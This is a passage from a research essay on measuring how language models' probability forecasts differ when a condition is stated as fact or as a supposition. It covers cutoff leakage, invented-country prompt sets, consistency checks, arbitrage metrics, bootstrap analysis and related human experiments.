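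A model may fail the test without using knowledge of later events, because it may react to the date itself. Qwen3's growth forecasts changed with the month, for example. But when Eliseev and Seleznev varied only the future date, the forecasts mostly moved much less than they had between the real and fake dates. Researchers studying framing can use the same method by running each pair under its true date and again under a distant one, as long as nothing else in the background reveals the year.

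*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures how often a model uses knowledge it was supposed to leave out. Its four tasks cover stock prices, the dates of unexpected events, facts about Wikipedia topics, and lists of research papers. For the first two, the researchers check that the model knows the answer when there is no cutoff, because a model that never learned the answer can't leak it.

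GPT-4o gave an event's exact date 67% of the time when the prompt placed it one week before the event, and 12% of the time when the prompt placed it a year before. An explicit instruction not to use later information reduced these rates to 38% and 3.5%. The same instruction did not help with Gemini 1.5 Pro at one week, where leakage of later information stayed above 97%.

Those models date from 2024, but Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* that newer ones still leak. They also found that the instruction "Use only information available before [date]" works better than "Assume today is [date]", and that it works better when placed before the question than after it.

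*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that had models restate their cutoff before answering. On questions where later events matter only through their consequences, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 51% to 65%, while asking it to think step by step lowered the rate to 25%. Forecasting an election after a government falls involves the same kind of causal reasoning, so about a third of the answers could be contaminated even with the better prompt.

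Dropping the events a model remembers is safer. A researcher can do this by reversing *ExAnte*'s memory check and keeping only the events the model can't recall. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) screened 20 events this way, asking a model when each had happened, whether it had reliable knowledge of them and which facts it could recall, and excluded 12. The screen relies on the model's own account of what it knows, so it will catch clear recall better than vague familiarity.

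### Invented events, supplied articles and search

A model can't remember an event that someone has just made up. In *NEOQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write 15 fictional timelines of ten news events each, and 1,800 news articles about them. They checked the names of people, places and organizations against Wikipedia to avoid well-known real ones.

The model that writes the story may retell a real one even if the names are changed. To avoid this, Glockner and colleagues had the model propose several developments at each step that could not all happen, and they picked one at random. For a framing test, a researcher could stop a timeline just before B and use the earlier events as the background.

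If a model recognizes that a country is invented, it may treat "The government has fallen" as part of a story, which is close to a supposition. The gap between its probabilities for the fact and supposition versions could then be small for invented countries even if it is large for real ones, so results from invented events alone are weak evidence of how it handles real news.

Supplying an article helps when the question is about a real event after the model's cutoff. An article reporting the fall makes it more believable, but the two prompts contain different information if only the factual one includes it. Both prompts should therefore include the article, after "The following report is true" in one and "Suppose that the following report is true" in the other. Both answers are then conditional on everything in the article, so a researcher should check it for other facts that bear on an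 election. Glockner and colleagues built their articles from chosen sentences and used a second model to check that the articles included the chosen facts and left out the others.

Search tools are a poor choice for a framing experiment, although they often solve the Maduro problem for someone who wants a forecast. A model that searches after the suppositional prompt may find out that the government has in fact fallen, or that parties are already campaigning, and the two prompts may lead to different searches. Search is also unpredictable. CJR notes that the companies don't disclose how their systems decide when to use it, and Perplexity's spokesperson told *Wired* that the system had flagged the magazine's Maduro question as "likely fraud" and used fewer resources on it. Jhang told the models not to use tools and discarded any answer where the logs recorded tool use.

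The best plan is probably to run two sets of question pairs with search turned off. One set would be about invented countries, so that the model's memory can't explain a gap between its answers to the fact and supposition versions. The other would be about real events after the model's cutoff, with articles supplied, to test whether the gap remains when the news is real.

### Checking that the model accepts the premise

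A researcher can measure premise acceptance by ending the factual prompt with a different question. The question should be about something that follows from B, such as whether the motion of no confidence passed, because a model asked "Has the government fallen?" may just repeat the sentence it has read. The answer should be 0.40 without the sentence about B and close to 1 with it. This check needs its own conversation, since asking whether the news is true may make the model less likely to accept it.

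The suppositional prompt needs the same check. When the model supposes that the government has fallen, it should also give a probability close to 1 that the motion passed. A lower answer means that the model hasn't fully adopted the supposition.

A model can give a statement a high probability without believing it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) placed false facts in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small model. Before any special training, the model went along with the false fact in 30% of its answers, but in only 8% did it do so without naming the prompt as its source. Words such as "false" and "wrong" also appeared more often in a readout of its internal activity when it was processing a false fact. Some of the facts were absurd, so a model would probably resist ordinary political news less.

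A model that goes along with B without believing it is treating the factual prompt as a supposition, which could hide a gap between the two probabilities. Sutradhar and Roger therefore test belief indirectly. For example, they tell the model that New York is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, then ask how high Canada's capital is above sea level. They also challenge the model's answer twice to see whether it changes. In the government example, phrases such as "in this scenario" in the reasoning behind a factual answer suggest that the model is only supposing B.

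The acceptable amount of doubt about B depends on how strongly B affects A. In the example, the two suppositional answers differ by 0.40, so each 0.01 of doubt about B should lower the factual answer by 0.004. An acceptance of 0.95 should therefore lower it by 0.02. If the researcher cares about gaps of 0.05 or more, a reasonable rule is to discard any pair in which doubt accounts for more than 0.02 of the gap. This rule allows more doubt when B has little effect on A.

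The researcher should set that limit before calculating any gaps and report how many pairs it removed. The drawback of discarding pairs is that only conditions the model readily accepts remain. The researcher could instead keep every pair and compare the factual answer with the answer that the measured doubt justifies.

Researchers should exclude a pair, whatever its acceptance, if the model can recall what happened, refuses to answer one of the prompts, or gives a probability close to 0 or 1 even when no condition is stated.

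### A prompt set for the government example

Every prompt starts with the same background, here about an invented country:

> Today is December 1, 2026. Keldovia is a parliamentary democracy, and its next general election is due in 2029. A dispute over the budget has split the governing coalition. Parliament voted this afternoon on a motion of no confidence. If the motion passed, the government has fallen. Parliament can then either approve a new government or call an early election.

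One of the sentences in the table follows, and then one of two questions. The election question is the one from the running example:

> What is the probability that the country holds a general election within the next three months? Answer with a number between 0 and 1.

The vote question checks what the model makes of B:

> What is the probability that the motion of no confidence passed? Answer with a number between 0 and 1.

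| Purpose | Sentence about B | Question | Example answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual framing | The government has fallen. | Election | 0.70 |
| Suppositional framing | Suppose that the government has fallen. | Election | 0.55 |
| No condition | None | Election | 0.31 |
| Supposing not-B | Suppose that the government has survived. | Election | 0.15 |
| Factual paraphrase | Note that the government has fallen. | Election | 0.69 |
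| Suppositional paraphrase | Assume that the government has fallen. | Election | 0.56 |
| Reported framing (optional) | A newspaper says that the government has fallen. | Election | 0.47 |
| Probability of B | None | Vote | 0.40 |
| Premise acceptance | The government has fallen. | Vote | 0.98 |
| Check on the supposition | Suppose that the government has fallen. | Vote | 1.00 |

The researcher runs each row in a separate conversation, in random order, with search and memory off. For a real country, the researcher replaces the background and adds the memory check.

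### Common faults

| Fault | Sign |
|---|---|
| The model remembers what happened | The answer with no condition is close to 0 or 1, or the forecasts change when only the date changes |
| The model doesn't believe B | Premise acceptance is low, and the factual answer is close to the one supposing not-B |
| The model treats the factual prompt as fiction | Its reasoning mentions a "scenario", or the gap appears for real countries but not for invented ones |
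| The model copies its first answer | The gap disappears in a shared conversation and returns in separate ones |
| The extra words cause the gap | A paraphrase moves the answer about as much as the change of framing does |
| The model takes "suppose" as a question about causes | Its reasoning covers only what the fall would bring about and ignores what the fall reveals about the crisis |
| The two prompts refer to different dates | The reasoning about the supposition considers a fall next week or next month |
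| The model has searched the web | The logs show a tool call, or the answer contains news that is not in the background |
| The definition of A is loose | The reasoning discusses what counts as a general election |
| The program reads the wrong number | The recorded probability differs from the one on the answer's last line |

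## How to score consistency and measure the gap

Keldovia is an invented country, so it will never hold the election in the forecast, and nobody can calculate a Brier score for the model's answers. A researcher can still find mistakes in those answers, because some sets of probabilities can't all be right. The same approach helps with real forecasts about distant events, since people making a decision that depends on the state of the world in 2040 can't wait until then to grade the forecast.

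### Grading forecasts without outcomes

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed checking consistency as a way to test models whose answers people can't grade. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because a team has to survive the group stage to win. If it gives less, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although nobody can say which.

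The method works even on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than people. In some positions where rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game, doing so changed the winning chances the program calculated by up to 69%.

Fluri and colleagues assembled 380 forecasting questions, most of them from an existing dataset, and gave them to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 1,220 variants. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong.

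| Check | What consistency requires | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Forecasts for later years move only in the possible direction (a world record in the 100 meters can't get slower) | 42.0% | 16.0% |
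| Bayes' rule | P(A\|B) × P(B) = P(B\|A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on every check except Bayes' rule, the only one that involves conditional probabilities. Fluri and colleagues suggest that complicated checks may therefore keep revealing faults as models improve. But part of the difference comes from the scoring. The score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the difference between its two sides, so a difference of 0.04 counts as a strong violation, whereas a negation pair has to be off by 0.2. In the government example, a coherent model would put the probability of a fall given an election at about 0.71, and an answer of 0.58 would count as a strong violation.

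### Ten checks and two scores

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) replaced these separate scores with two that work for any check. It also automated question writing.

They began with 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles, all with known outcomes. GPT-4o combined the questions into logically related sets. Many combinations would have been absurd (their example is SpaceX's value given a rise in Sri Lanka's rice production), so a model rated how relevant the questions were to each other, and the researchers kept the 200 highest-rated combinations for each check. Another model call rejected sets without the intended logical structure. The forecaster answered each question separately.

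| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is no higher than P(B) |
| And | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and no lower than P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
| Or | P(A or B) is no lower than P(A) or P(B), and no higher than P(A) + P(B) |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) |
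| Conditional | P(B) × P(A\|B) = P(A and B) |
| Double conditional | P(B) × P(A\|B) × P(C\|A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A\|B) × P(B) + P(A\|not B) × P(not B) |

The *arbitrage metric* is the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecaster's probabilities. If the prices never changed, the bettor could multiply that profit without limit by raising the stakes. For that reason, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses Dutch books only for a yes-or-no verdict. Paleka and colleagues instead imagine a market maker that changes its prices as people trade. A bettor who moves the price of an event from f to p earns ln(p/f) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)) if it doesn't, where ln is the natural logarithm. One of these is always a loss. The bettor adds up the results over all the questions in the set and chooses the new prices that make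 the worst possible total as high as it can be:

arbitrage metric = the highest, over all new prices, of the lowest total profit over all possible outcomes

For two wordings of one question with probabilities f and g, this works out to

−2 ln( √(f × g) + √((1 − f) × (1 − g)) )

If a model gives 0.70 to one wording and 0.40 to the other, the bettor does best by moving both prices to 0.555, which earns 0.095 whether or not the event happens. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a violation. That is roughly what the bettor would earn from a forecaster who gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite.

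The *frequentist metric* allows for noise differently. It is based on an imaginary forecaster that simulates the world 400 times and reports how often each event happened, so its answers would be slightly inconsistent by chance. The metric divides the size of a violation by a measure of that chance error and counts the violation if the result is above 0.129, which the imaginary forecaster would exceed only about 1% of the time.

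### The conditional check on the government example

The model gives a probability of 0.40 to a fall and 0.55 to an election supposing a fall, which together imply 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22 for "fall and election". If the model gives 0.30 when asked directly for the probability of "fall and election", that answer is 0.08 higher than its other two answers imply.

That breaks the rules of probability, and a bettor trading at fixed prices could profit from it. For $0.55, he buys a bet that pays $1 if the government falls and there is an election, and refunds his $0.55 if the government survives. For $0.30, he sells a bet that pays $1 if the government falls and there is an election, with no refund. He also pays $0.22 for a bet that returns $0.55 if the government falls. He makes $0.08 whatever happens, which is the difference between 0.30 and 0.22.

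For the arbitrage metric, let x be the product, 0.22, and y the stated 0.30. The formula has the same form as the one for two wordings:

−2 ln( √(0.22 × 0.30) + √(0.78 × 0.70) ) = 0.0084

The bettor gets this by moving the three prices to about 0.43 for a fall, 0.60 for an election given a fall, and 0.26 for both. It is just under the limit of 0.01, so the model passes. For the frequentist metric, the formula is

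|x − y| / √( x × [P(B)(1 − P(A|B)) + P(A|B)(1 − P(B))] + y(1 − y) + 0.001 )

which comes to 0.08/0.569 = 0.141. That is above 0.129, so the model fails. An answer of 0.31 would have failed on both metrics. A percentage of failed checks can therefore depend on where the researcher puts the limit, and it should appear alongside the average size of the violations.

In this check, the model only ever supposes that the government has fallen, so all its answers rest on the same information. Paleka and colleagues leave out a separate check on updating because "conditional probabilities are already covered" by the other checks. That would be enough for a forecaster that follows conditionalization. But a model can pass perfectly with answers of 0.40, 0.55 and 0.22, and still give an election 0.70 when a user tells it that the government has fallen. A model can also fail the check without a framing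 gap, if it gives 0.30 to "fall and election" but 0.55 to an election under both framings.

Adding the "fall and election" question to a framing experiment is still worthwhile because it provides a second estimate of the conditional probability. If the model answers 0.30, the implied probability of an election given a fall is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. This is much closer to the factual answer of 0.70 than to the suppositional answer of 0.55, so the suppositional prompt may be producing the odd answer. If the model answers 0.22, the implied probability is 0.55, which matches the suppositional answer, and the factual answer needs explaining.

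### Whether consistent models are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues could compare consistency with accuracy because all the platform and news questions had known outcomes. They tested eight models, most of them with and without step-by-step reasoning, and dropped any forecaster that did worse than answering 50% to every question.

Models that violated the conditional check more tended to have worse Brier scores. With the arbitrage metric, the correlation was 0.92 on the platform questions and 0.71 on the news questions, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Violations of the negation check were a much weaker guide to Brier scores, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. For comparison, the models' error rates on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38.

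The correlation of 0.92 is probably somewhat too high, because it is the largest of 40, each based on only about a dozen forecasters, and several of those were the same model with a different prompt. But luck is unlikely to explain all of it, because the conditional check had a correlation of at least 0.69 with both metrics on both sets of questions. Paleka and colleagues also point out that better models may simply be better at both consistency and forecasting.

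If inconsistency caused bad forecasts, removing it should improve them. To test this, the researchers built ArbitrageForecaster, which asks a model a question along with related ones and returns the price the bettor would have set. For the two wordings that got 0.70 and 0.40, it would return 0.555. ArbitrageForecaster can also be applied to its own output, and the researchers did this with GPT-4o mini, up to four layers deep.

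With the negation check, the average negation violation fell from 0.036 to 0.004, but conditional violations rose from 0.062 to 0.131 and the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. Four rounds with the expected evidence check instead lowered conditional violations to 0.040 and improved the Brier score to 0.173. They concluded that the method makes a forecaster more consistent on the check it uses but doesn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks. Fluri and colleagues had found a similar tradeoff when they told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question before answering. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

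A newer system improves both consistency and accuracy. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to revise groups of related forecasts using the reasoning behind each one. Applied to a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search, it cut three kinds of inconsistency by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. Another language model, given the same task without training, made the forecasts perfectly consistent but 4% less accurate. The gain in accuracy seems to come from identifying which forecast had the worse reasoning, since a system can make the numbers agree without doing that. The paper doesn't cover conditional probabilities, so we don't know whether the method would help with those too.

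Training a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions can also make it more consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a finding by Chandak and colleagues that such training reduced a model's violations on Paleka's benchmark, although it did not target consistency.

### Finding the best possible set of bets

Some simple checks no longer separate models well. Most models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on checks such as not giving bitcoin a higher chance of ending the year above $220,000 than above $200,000. Even a long list of checks may also miss some inconsistencies.

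The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities fits the rules of probability if and only if nobody can construct a Dutch book against it. So if a researcher searches every possible combination of bets and finds no sure profit, no other test of the same answers would find an inconsistency. Andrews recommends giving the model the same role in every question, because it isn't clear that a model should give the same probabilities as a cautious banker and as a campaign adviser. In a framing experiment, any role instructions therefore have to be identical in the factual and suppositional prompts.

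Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, put the search into practice with a *linear program*, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly and exactly. The first step is to list every outcome that the events can distinguish. For a fall and an election there are four, since either can happen with or without the other. The bettor puts a stake b on each event at the model's price p, with a negative stake for a bet against it. In any one outcome, the profit is the sum of

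b × (1 − p) for events that happen, and −b × p for events that don't

The program finds the stakes that make the lowest of these profits as high as possible, with the stakes adding up to no more than $1 so that the answer is finite. The result also measures how incoherent the probabilities are, because the whole set can be made coherent by changing each one by at most that amount, and no smaller limit would be enough.

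In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a stock return landing in one range, 0.3833 to it landing in the adjacent range, and 0.8167 to it landing in either. The first two add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third. A bettor who stakes a third of a dollar on each of the three events, for the separate ranges and against the combined one, makes a third of that difference, or about $0.011. Raising the first two probabilities by 0.011 and lowering the third by the same amount would remove the inconsistency.

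The test covered 15 models and 100 combinations of a stock and a date. Each model saw the stock's last 60 daily returns and gave probabilities for 14 events about the next day, each in a separate session. The guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from about $0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to $0.20 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the models ranked similarly on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the models had been trained on data from after the test dates, which may have helped their accuracy.

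That supports the link between consistency and accuracy that Paleka and colleagues found, this time with recent models and a stricter test. It is still a link across models, and coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

Three of their further results, all for GPT-OSS-120B, matter for anyone writing framing prompts.

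Inconsistency grew when the questions linked two stocks or two days. Conditional forecasts also link events, so a model that does well on single events may do worse on these forecasts.

The researchers added short, irrelevant remarks from the user, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most made the answers less coherent, some by a factor of about ten. The worst were remarks that the user felt optimistic or had a gut feeling of about 70%. If such remarks can disturb the answers, the words "suppose that" might too, regardless of their meaning.

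Finally, asking about all 14 events in one prompt removed almost all of the inconsistency. Putting both framings in one conversation could likewise hide a gap that users would still see when they ask one question at a time.

The linear program can't detect a framing gap either, because the factual prompt adds the information that B has happened. The researcher has to compare the two framings directly.

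### How large a gap of 0.15 is

The simplest measure is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15. It is the right measure when the harm from an error is proportional to the error's size.

A second measure uses *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.70 has log-odds of 0.85, and 0.55 has log-odds of 0.20, so the gap is about 0.65. The same difference in probability gives a larger gap near 0 or 1, which is appropriate for measuring how much evidence would justify a change. A gap of 0.65 means that the odds of an election are 1.9 times as high under the factual framing. Users' reporting habits would have to differ by the same factor to justify the gap.

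A third measure is the sure loss from the betting argument over time, which equals P(B) × gap. For bets that pay $1, the loss is 0.40 × 0.15 = $0.06. Multiplying by P(B) accounts for how often the gap would matter.

| P(B) | Suppositional answer | Factual answer | Gap in probability | Gap in log-odds | Sure loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.65 | $0.06 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 1.56 | $0.06 |
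| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.65 | $0.0075 |
| 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.70 | $0.004 |

The last row shows the weakness of log-odds. A model that usually writes two decimals can produce a larger gap than the one in the government example by moving from 0.98 to 0.99. Answers of exactly 0 or 1 have no log-odds, so the researcher has to decide in advance how to treat them, for instance by replacing them with 0.01 and 0.99. The weakness of the sure loss is that it is tiny when B is unlikely, and unlikely events are often the ones people most want conditional forecasts about.

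The difference in probability is the best main result, with log-odds as a check that the conclusion doesn't depend on the scale. The sure loss is useful mainly if someone will use the model to bet or set prices. A comparison with known errors also helps. If the two prompts were only different wordings of one question, the paraphrase formula would give 0.70 and 0.55 a score of 0.024, more than twice Paleka's limit.

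### Separating the gap from random variation

A model's answers to the same prompt can vary from run to run. The amount of variation depends on the model and its settings, especially the *temperature*, which controls how often the software picks a less likely token. When Andrews and Sarkar ran each prompt five times on GPT-OSS-120B, 95% of the prompts got the same answer every time, even at a temperature of 1. Fluri and colleagues repeated identical questions four times and found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong paraphrase violations. Neither figure will hold for every model, so researchers studying framing have to measure this variation in the models they test.

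*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* shows how to check whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. Its main experiment tested seven models on 240 scenarios, such as whether to accept a medical treatment. Stating the probability of failure instead of the probability of success changed the recommendation (yes, no or uncertain) in 32.4% of cases. To find out how much of this could be chance, the researchers ran each prompt three times on three of the models, using conversational versions of 32 scenarios. Two runs of the same prompt disagreed 7.1% of the time. When one run stated the probability of success and the other the probability of failure, they disagreed 34.3% of the time, so chance explains only a small part of the effect.

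They also used the *bootstrap* to estimate how much the results depended on which scenarios they used. A computer draws 240 scenarios at random from the original 240, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the result. It does this 5,000 times. The range containing the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval, which was 30.5% to 34.4% here.

The computer draws whole scenarios, each with all its answers, because answers about one country share the same background and tend to be high or low together. A researcher who ran two prompts 100 times each on a single country would have 200 answers but would know about only one country. Treating those answers as independent would make the result look far more certain than it is.

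For differences in numerical ratings, the study adds a *sign-flip test*. If the wording had no effect, each scenario's difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. The test therefore flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

The same methods apply to framing gaps. The researcher averages the repeated answers to each prompt, subtracts one framing's average from the other's to get one gap per scenario, and then resamples the scenarios. The gaps should keep their plus and minus signs when they are averaged. Without the signs, gaps of −0.03 and 0.03 no longer cancel, so random variation alone produces a positive average. But a model with real gaps in both directions could average zero when the signs are kept, so it helps to show the gap for every scenario as well.

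### An invented example

The numbers below are made up. A researcher gives one model the factual and suppositional prompts for six invented countries and runs each prompt three times.

| Country | Factual answers | Suppositional answers | Gap in averages | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keldovia | 0.70, 0.72, 0.68 | 0.55, 0.53, 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Ostreva | 0.60, 0.62, 0.58 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
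| Marland | 0.40, 0.45, 0.35 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Tavony | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.75, 0.77, 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Belcara | 0.25, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Orsenia | 0.65, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The average gap is 0.075, half of what Keldovia alone would have suggested. In log-odds it is 0.34.

Two answers to the same prompt differ by 0.031 on average in absolute value, while a factual and a suppositional answer for the same country differ by 0.082, so the framing seems to add to the random variation. The signs still matter, because the average absolute difference can be above zero even when there is no gap. Orsenia's answers under the two framings differ by 0.033 on average, although its gap is zero.

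With only six countries, the researcher can compute the bootstrap exactly instead of drawing at random. The 95% interval runs from 0.033 to 0.117, which excludes zero. The sign-flip test gives weaker evidence. Five countries have a gap, all in the same direction, and if each direction were equally likely, that would happen in 2 of 32 cases, or about 6%. Bootstrap intervals are known to be too narrow with so few scenarios, and this one could hardly have included zero, since none of the six gaps is negative. The model probably has a gap, but the researcher needs to test more countries.

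Running the same prompts more often would not help much, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between countries. The gaps in the table have a standard deviation of 0.052. If that is typical, measuring the average gap to within 0.01 would take about 105 countries.

The interval also covers only the wording that the researcher used, so the paraphrased prompts ("Note that" and "Assume that") need the same analysis.

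## What comparisons have found in people and in language models

Zhao and colleagues compared learning with supposing in three experiments with undergraduates at Princeton University. One group learned that B was true, another only supposed it, and both gave a probability for A. Each student in the supposing group got the same questions as a partner in the learning group, so the researchers could compare the two partners' answers.

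### Two experiments with cards

Forty students took part in the first experiment, 20 in each group. They saw five decks of 20 cards. Every card had a green or yellow square on its top half and a dog or a duck on its bottom half. The experimenter showed each card for about half a second, too fast for the student to count. The student then shuffled the deck and drew one card without seeing its face.

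For the learning group, the experimenter uncovered half of the card. A student might see a green square and then say how likely it was that the other half showed a dog. For the supposing group, the experimenter left the card face down and asked how likely it was that one half showed a dog, supposing that the other half showed a green square.

The two groups should have agreed. The experimenter chose at random which half of the card to uncover, so if a card had a green square, the student was as likely to see it whether the card had a dog or a duck. So, unlike in the Monty Hall problem, seeing the green square justifies the same probability as supposing it. If the deck had nine green dogs and two green ducks, the probability of a dog was 9/11, or about 0.82.

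A second experiment used 40 new students and decks in which color and animal were more closely linked. In the table, the error is the distance between a student's answer and the right one. The last column gives the error, calculated from the contents of the decks, that someone would have if they always answered 0.5.

| Decks | Average answer, learned | Average answer, supposed | Average error, learned | Average error, supposed | Error of always answering 0.5 |
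|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.16 | about 0.13 |
| Second experiment | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.21 | about 0.30 |

The average answers hardly differ, but this design would keep the averages close even if individual answers were wrong. The experimenter chose at random whether to ask about the dog or the duck, and someone who gives the dog too high a probability gives the duck too low a one, so these errors cancel out over many questions.

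The errors don't cancel out, and they were larger in the supposing group in both experiments. In each, the student who learned was more accurate than the partner who supposed in 16 of the 20 pairs. With the first decks, the supposing students did slightly worse than if they had ignored the cards and always answered 0.5.

The supposing group's answers were farther from 0.5 than the learning group's in the first experiment and closer to it in the second, so the supposing group wasn't simply too cautious. The card experiments are good evidence that people are less accurate when they suppose something than when they learn it, but they don't show that supposing pushes the answer in a particular direction.

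### The 1992 election

The third experiment is closer to forecasting. Sixty students, most of them too young to remember the 1992 presidential election, estimated whether Bill Clinton had won or lost in 20 states whose results were hard to guess.

In the learning group, the experimenter looked up one state's result on a website while the student watched. If Clinton had won that state, the student gave the probability that he had also won a second one; if he had lost it, the student gave the probability that he had also lost the second. Students in the supposing group answered the same questions "supposing that" he had won or lost the first state. A control group was asked about the second state with no mention of a first. Each group had 20 students, and each student answered five questions.

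| Group | Average probability | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the first result | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Supposed the first result | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| No first result | 0.51 | 0.29 |

Supposing a result moved the average by only 0.02 from the control group's, a shift that chance could easily explain. Learning the result moved the average by 0.13, so the framing gap was 0.11. The supposing group's Brier score was no better than if everyone had always answered 0.5.

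Clinton had the same result in both states in 60% of the pairs, so the learning group's average of 0.64 was a little too high and the supposing group's 0.53 was too low. The learning group was also better at distinguishing pairs with matching results from pairs with different ones. Its averages were 0.72 for matching pairs and 0.50 for the others, compared with 0.55 and 0.48 in the supposing group.

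The design has a problem, though. By the fifth question, a student in the learning group had seen the real results for five states, while a student in the supposing group had seen none. After the first question, the learning group also knew the earlier results, so conditionalization no longer requires the two groups to agree. The published averages cover all five questions, so it is unclear how much of the 0.11 was already there on the first. The card experiments avoid this problem because each question used a new deck.

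The loss of accuracy is better supported, since it appeared in all three experiments. The gap in a consistent direction comes from one experiment with 20 students in each group.

### Why supposing might be harder

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the students who supposed B couldn't imagine what they would think if they really believed it. In their example, you would probably struggle to say in advance how likely other events would seem if you discovered that lions were roaming your neighborhood. Another possible explanation is anchoring, in which people's answers stay close to those they would give with no condition.

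In the government example, the model gives an election a probability of 0.31 with no condition. Supposing the condition raises this by 0.24, to 0.55, and stating it as fact raises it by 0.39, to 0.70. If the model were making the same mistake as the students, the 0.55 would be the doubtful figure.

People can estimate probabilities accurately under some suppositions. In *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability*, Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009) showed 45 students sets of 20 colored shapes in quick flashes and then asked, for example, how likely a randomly chosen shape was to be a square, assuming it was red. The correct answers for three kinds of set were 0.33, 0.67 and 0.89, and the students' average answers were 0.35, 0.63 and 0.82. The students had just seen the relevant shapes, so they had less to imagine than someone supposing an election result.

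The same experiment shows that the ratio P(A and B)/P(B) can be a poor check on a suppositional answer. The researchers also asked each student for the probability of a red square and the probability of a red shape. Dividing the first by the second gave averages of 0.70, 0.93 and 1.03, which were far from the right answers, and the last is impossible for a probability. The ratios were wrong because the students had overestimated the probability of the combination and underestimated that of the single event. If the ratio calculated from a model's answer for "fall and election" disagrees with its suppositional answer, the model may be making the same mistake, and the suppositional answer may be the better one.

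### No direct test in language models

A limited search of research papers found no experiment that gives a language model B as fact in one prompt and as a supposition in another, then compares its probabilities for A, though the search may have missed one. A researcher could easily run one using the questions that Zhao and colleagues gave their students. Jhang looked for a slightly different experiment, one comparing how far stated and reported information move a model's probability, and also found no earlier example.

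So there is no good estimate of the framing gap in current models, and even its usual direction is unknown. Researchers have measured how models respond to facts, reports, suppositions and instructions, but in separate experiments.

### Stated and reported information

Jhang's experiment comes closest, because it keeps the new information the same and changes only how the prompt presents it. The items come from a dataset of everyday scenes described in image captions. Each item has a statement that may be true of the scene, and people wrote one sentence that makes the statement more likely and another that makes it less likely. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby weakens that conclusion.

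Jhang asked for the probability of the statement before and after adding such a sentence, and measured how many percentage points it moved in the expected direction. Jhang tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings. Two small models that Jhang ran locally answered all 240 pairs of sentences, and the other 13 configurations answered 120 of them.

When the prompt presented the sentence as something learned, all 15 models moved in the expected direction, by an average of 16.1 to 28.9 points. When the prompt attributed it to "someone", 13 of them moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less. The difference was 0.9 points for gpt-oss-120b, and Qwen3.5-4B moved 0.6 points *more* with the attribution, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

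Most of the effects were small. Jhang had decided in advance that a difference below five points would matter little, and only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, at 8.9 points, was clearly above that threshold. These five configurations also show different patterns that can't be seen in the averages.

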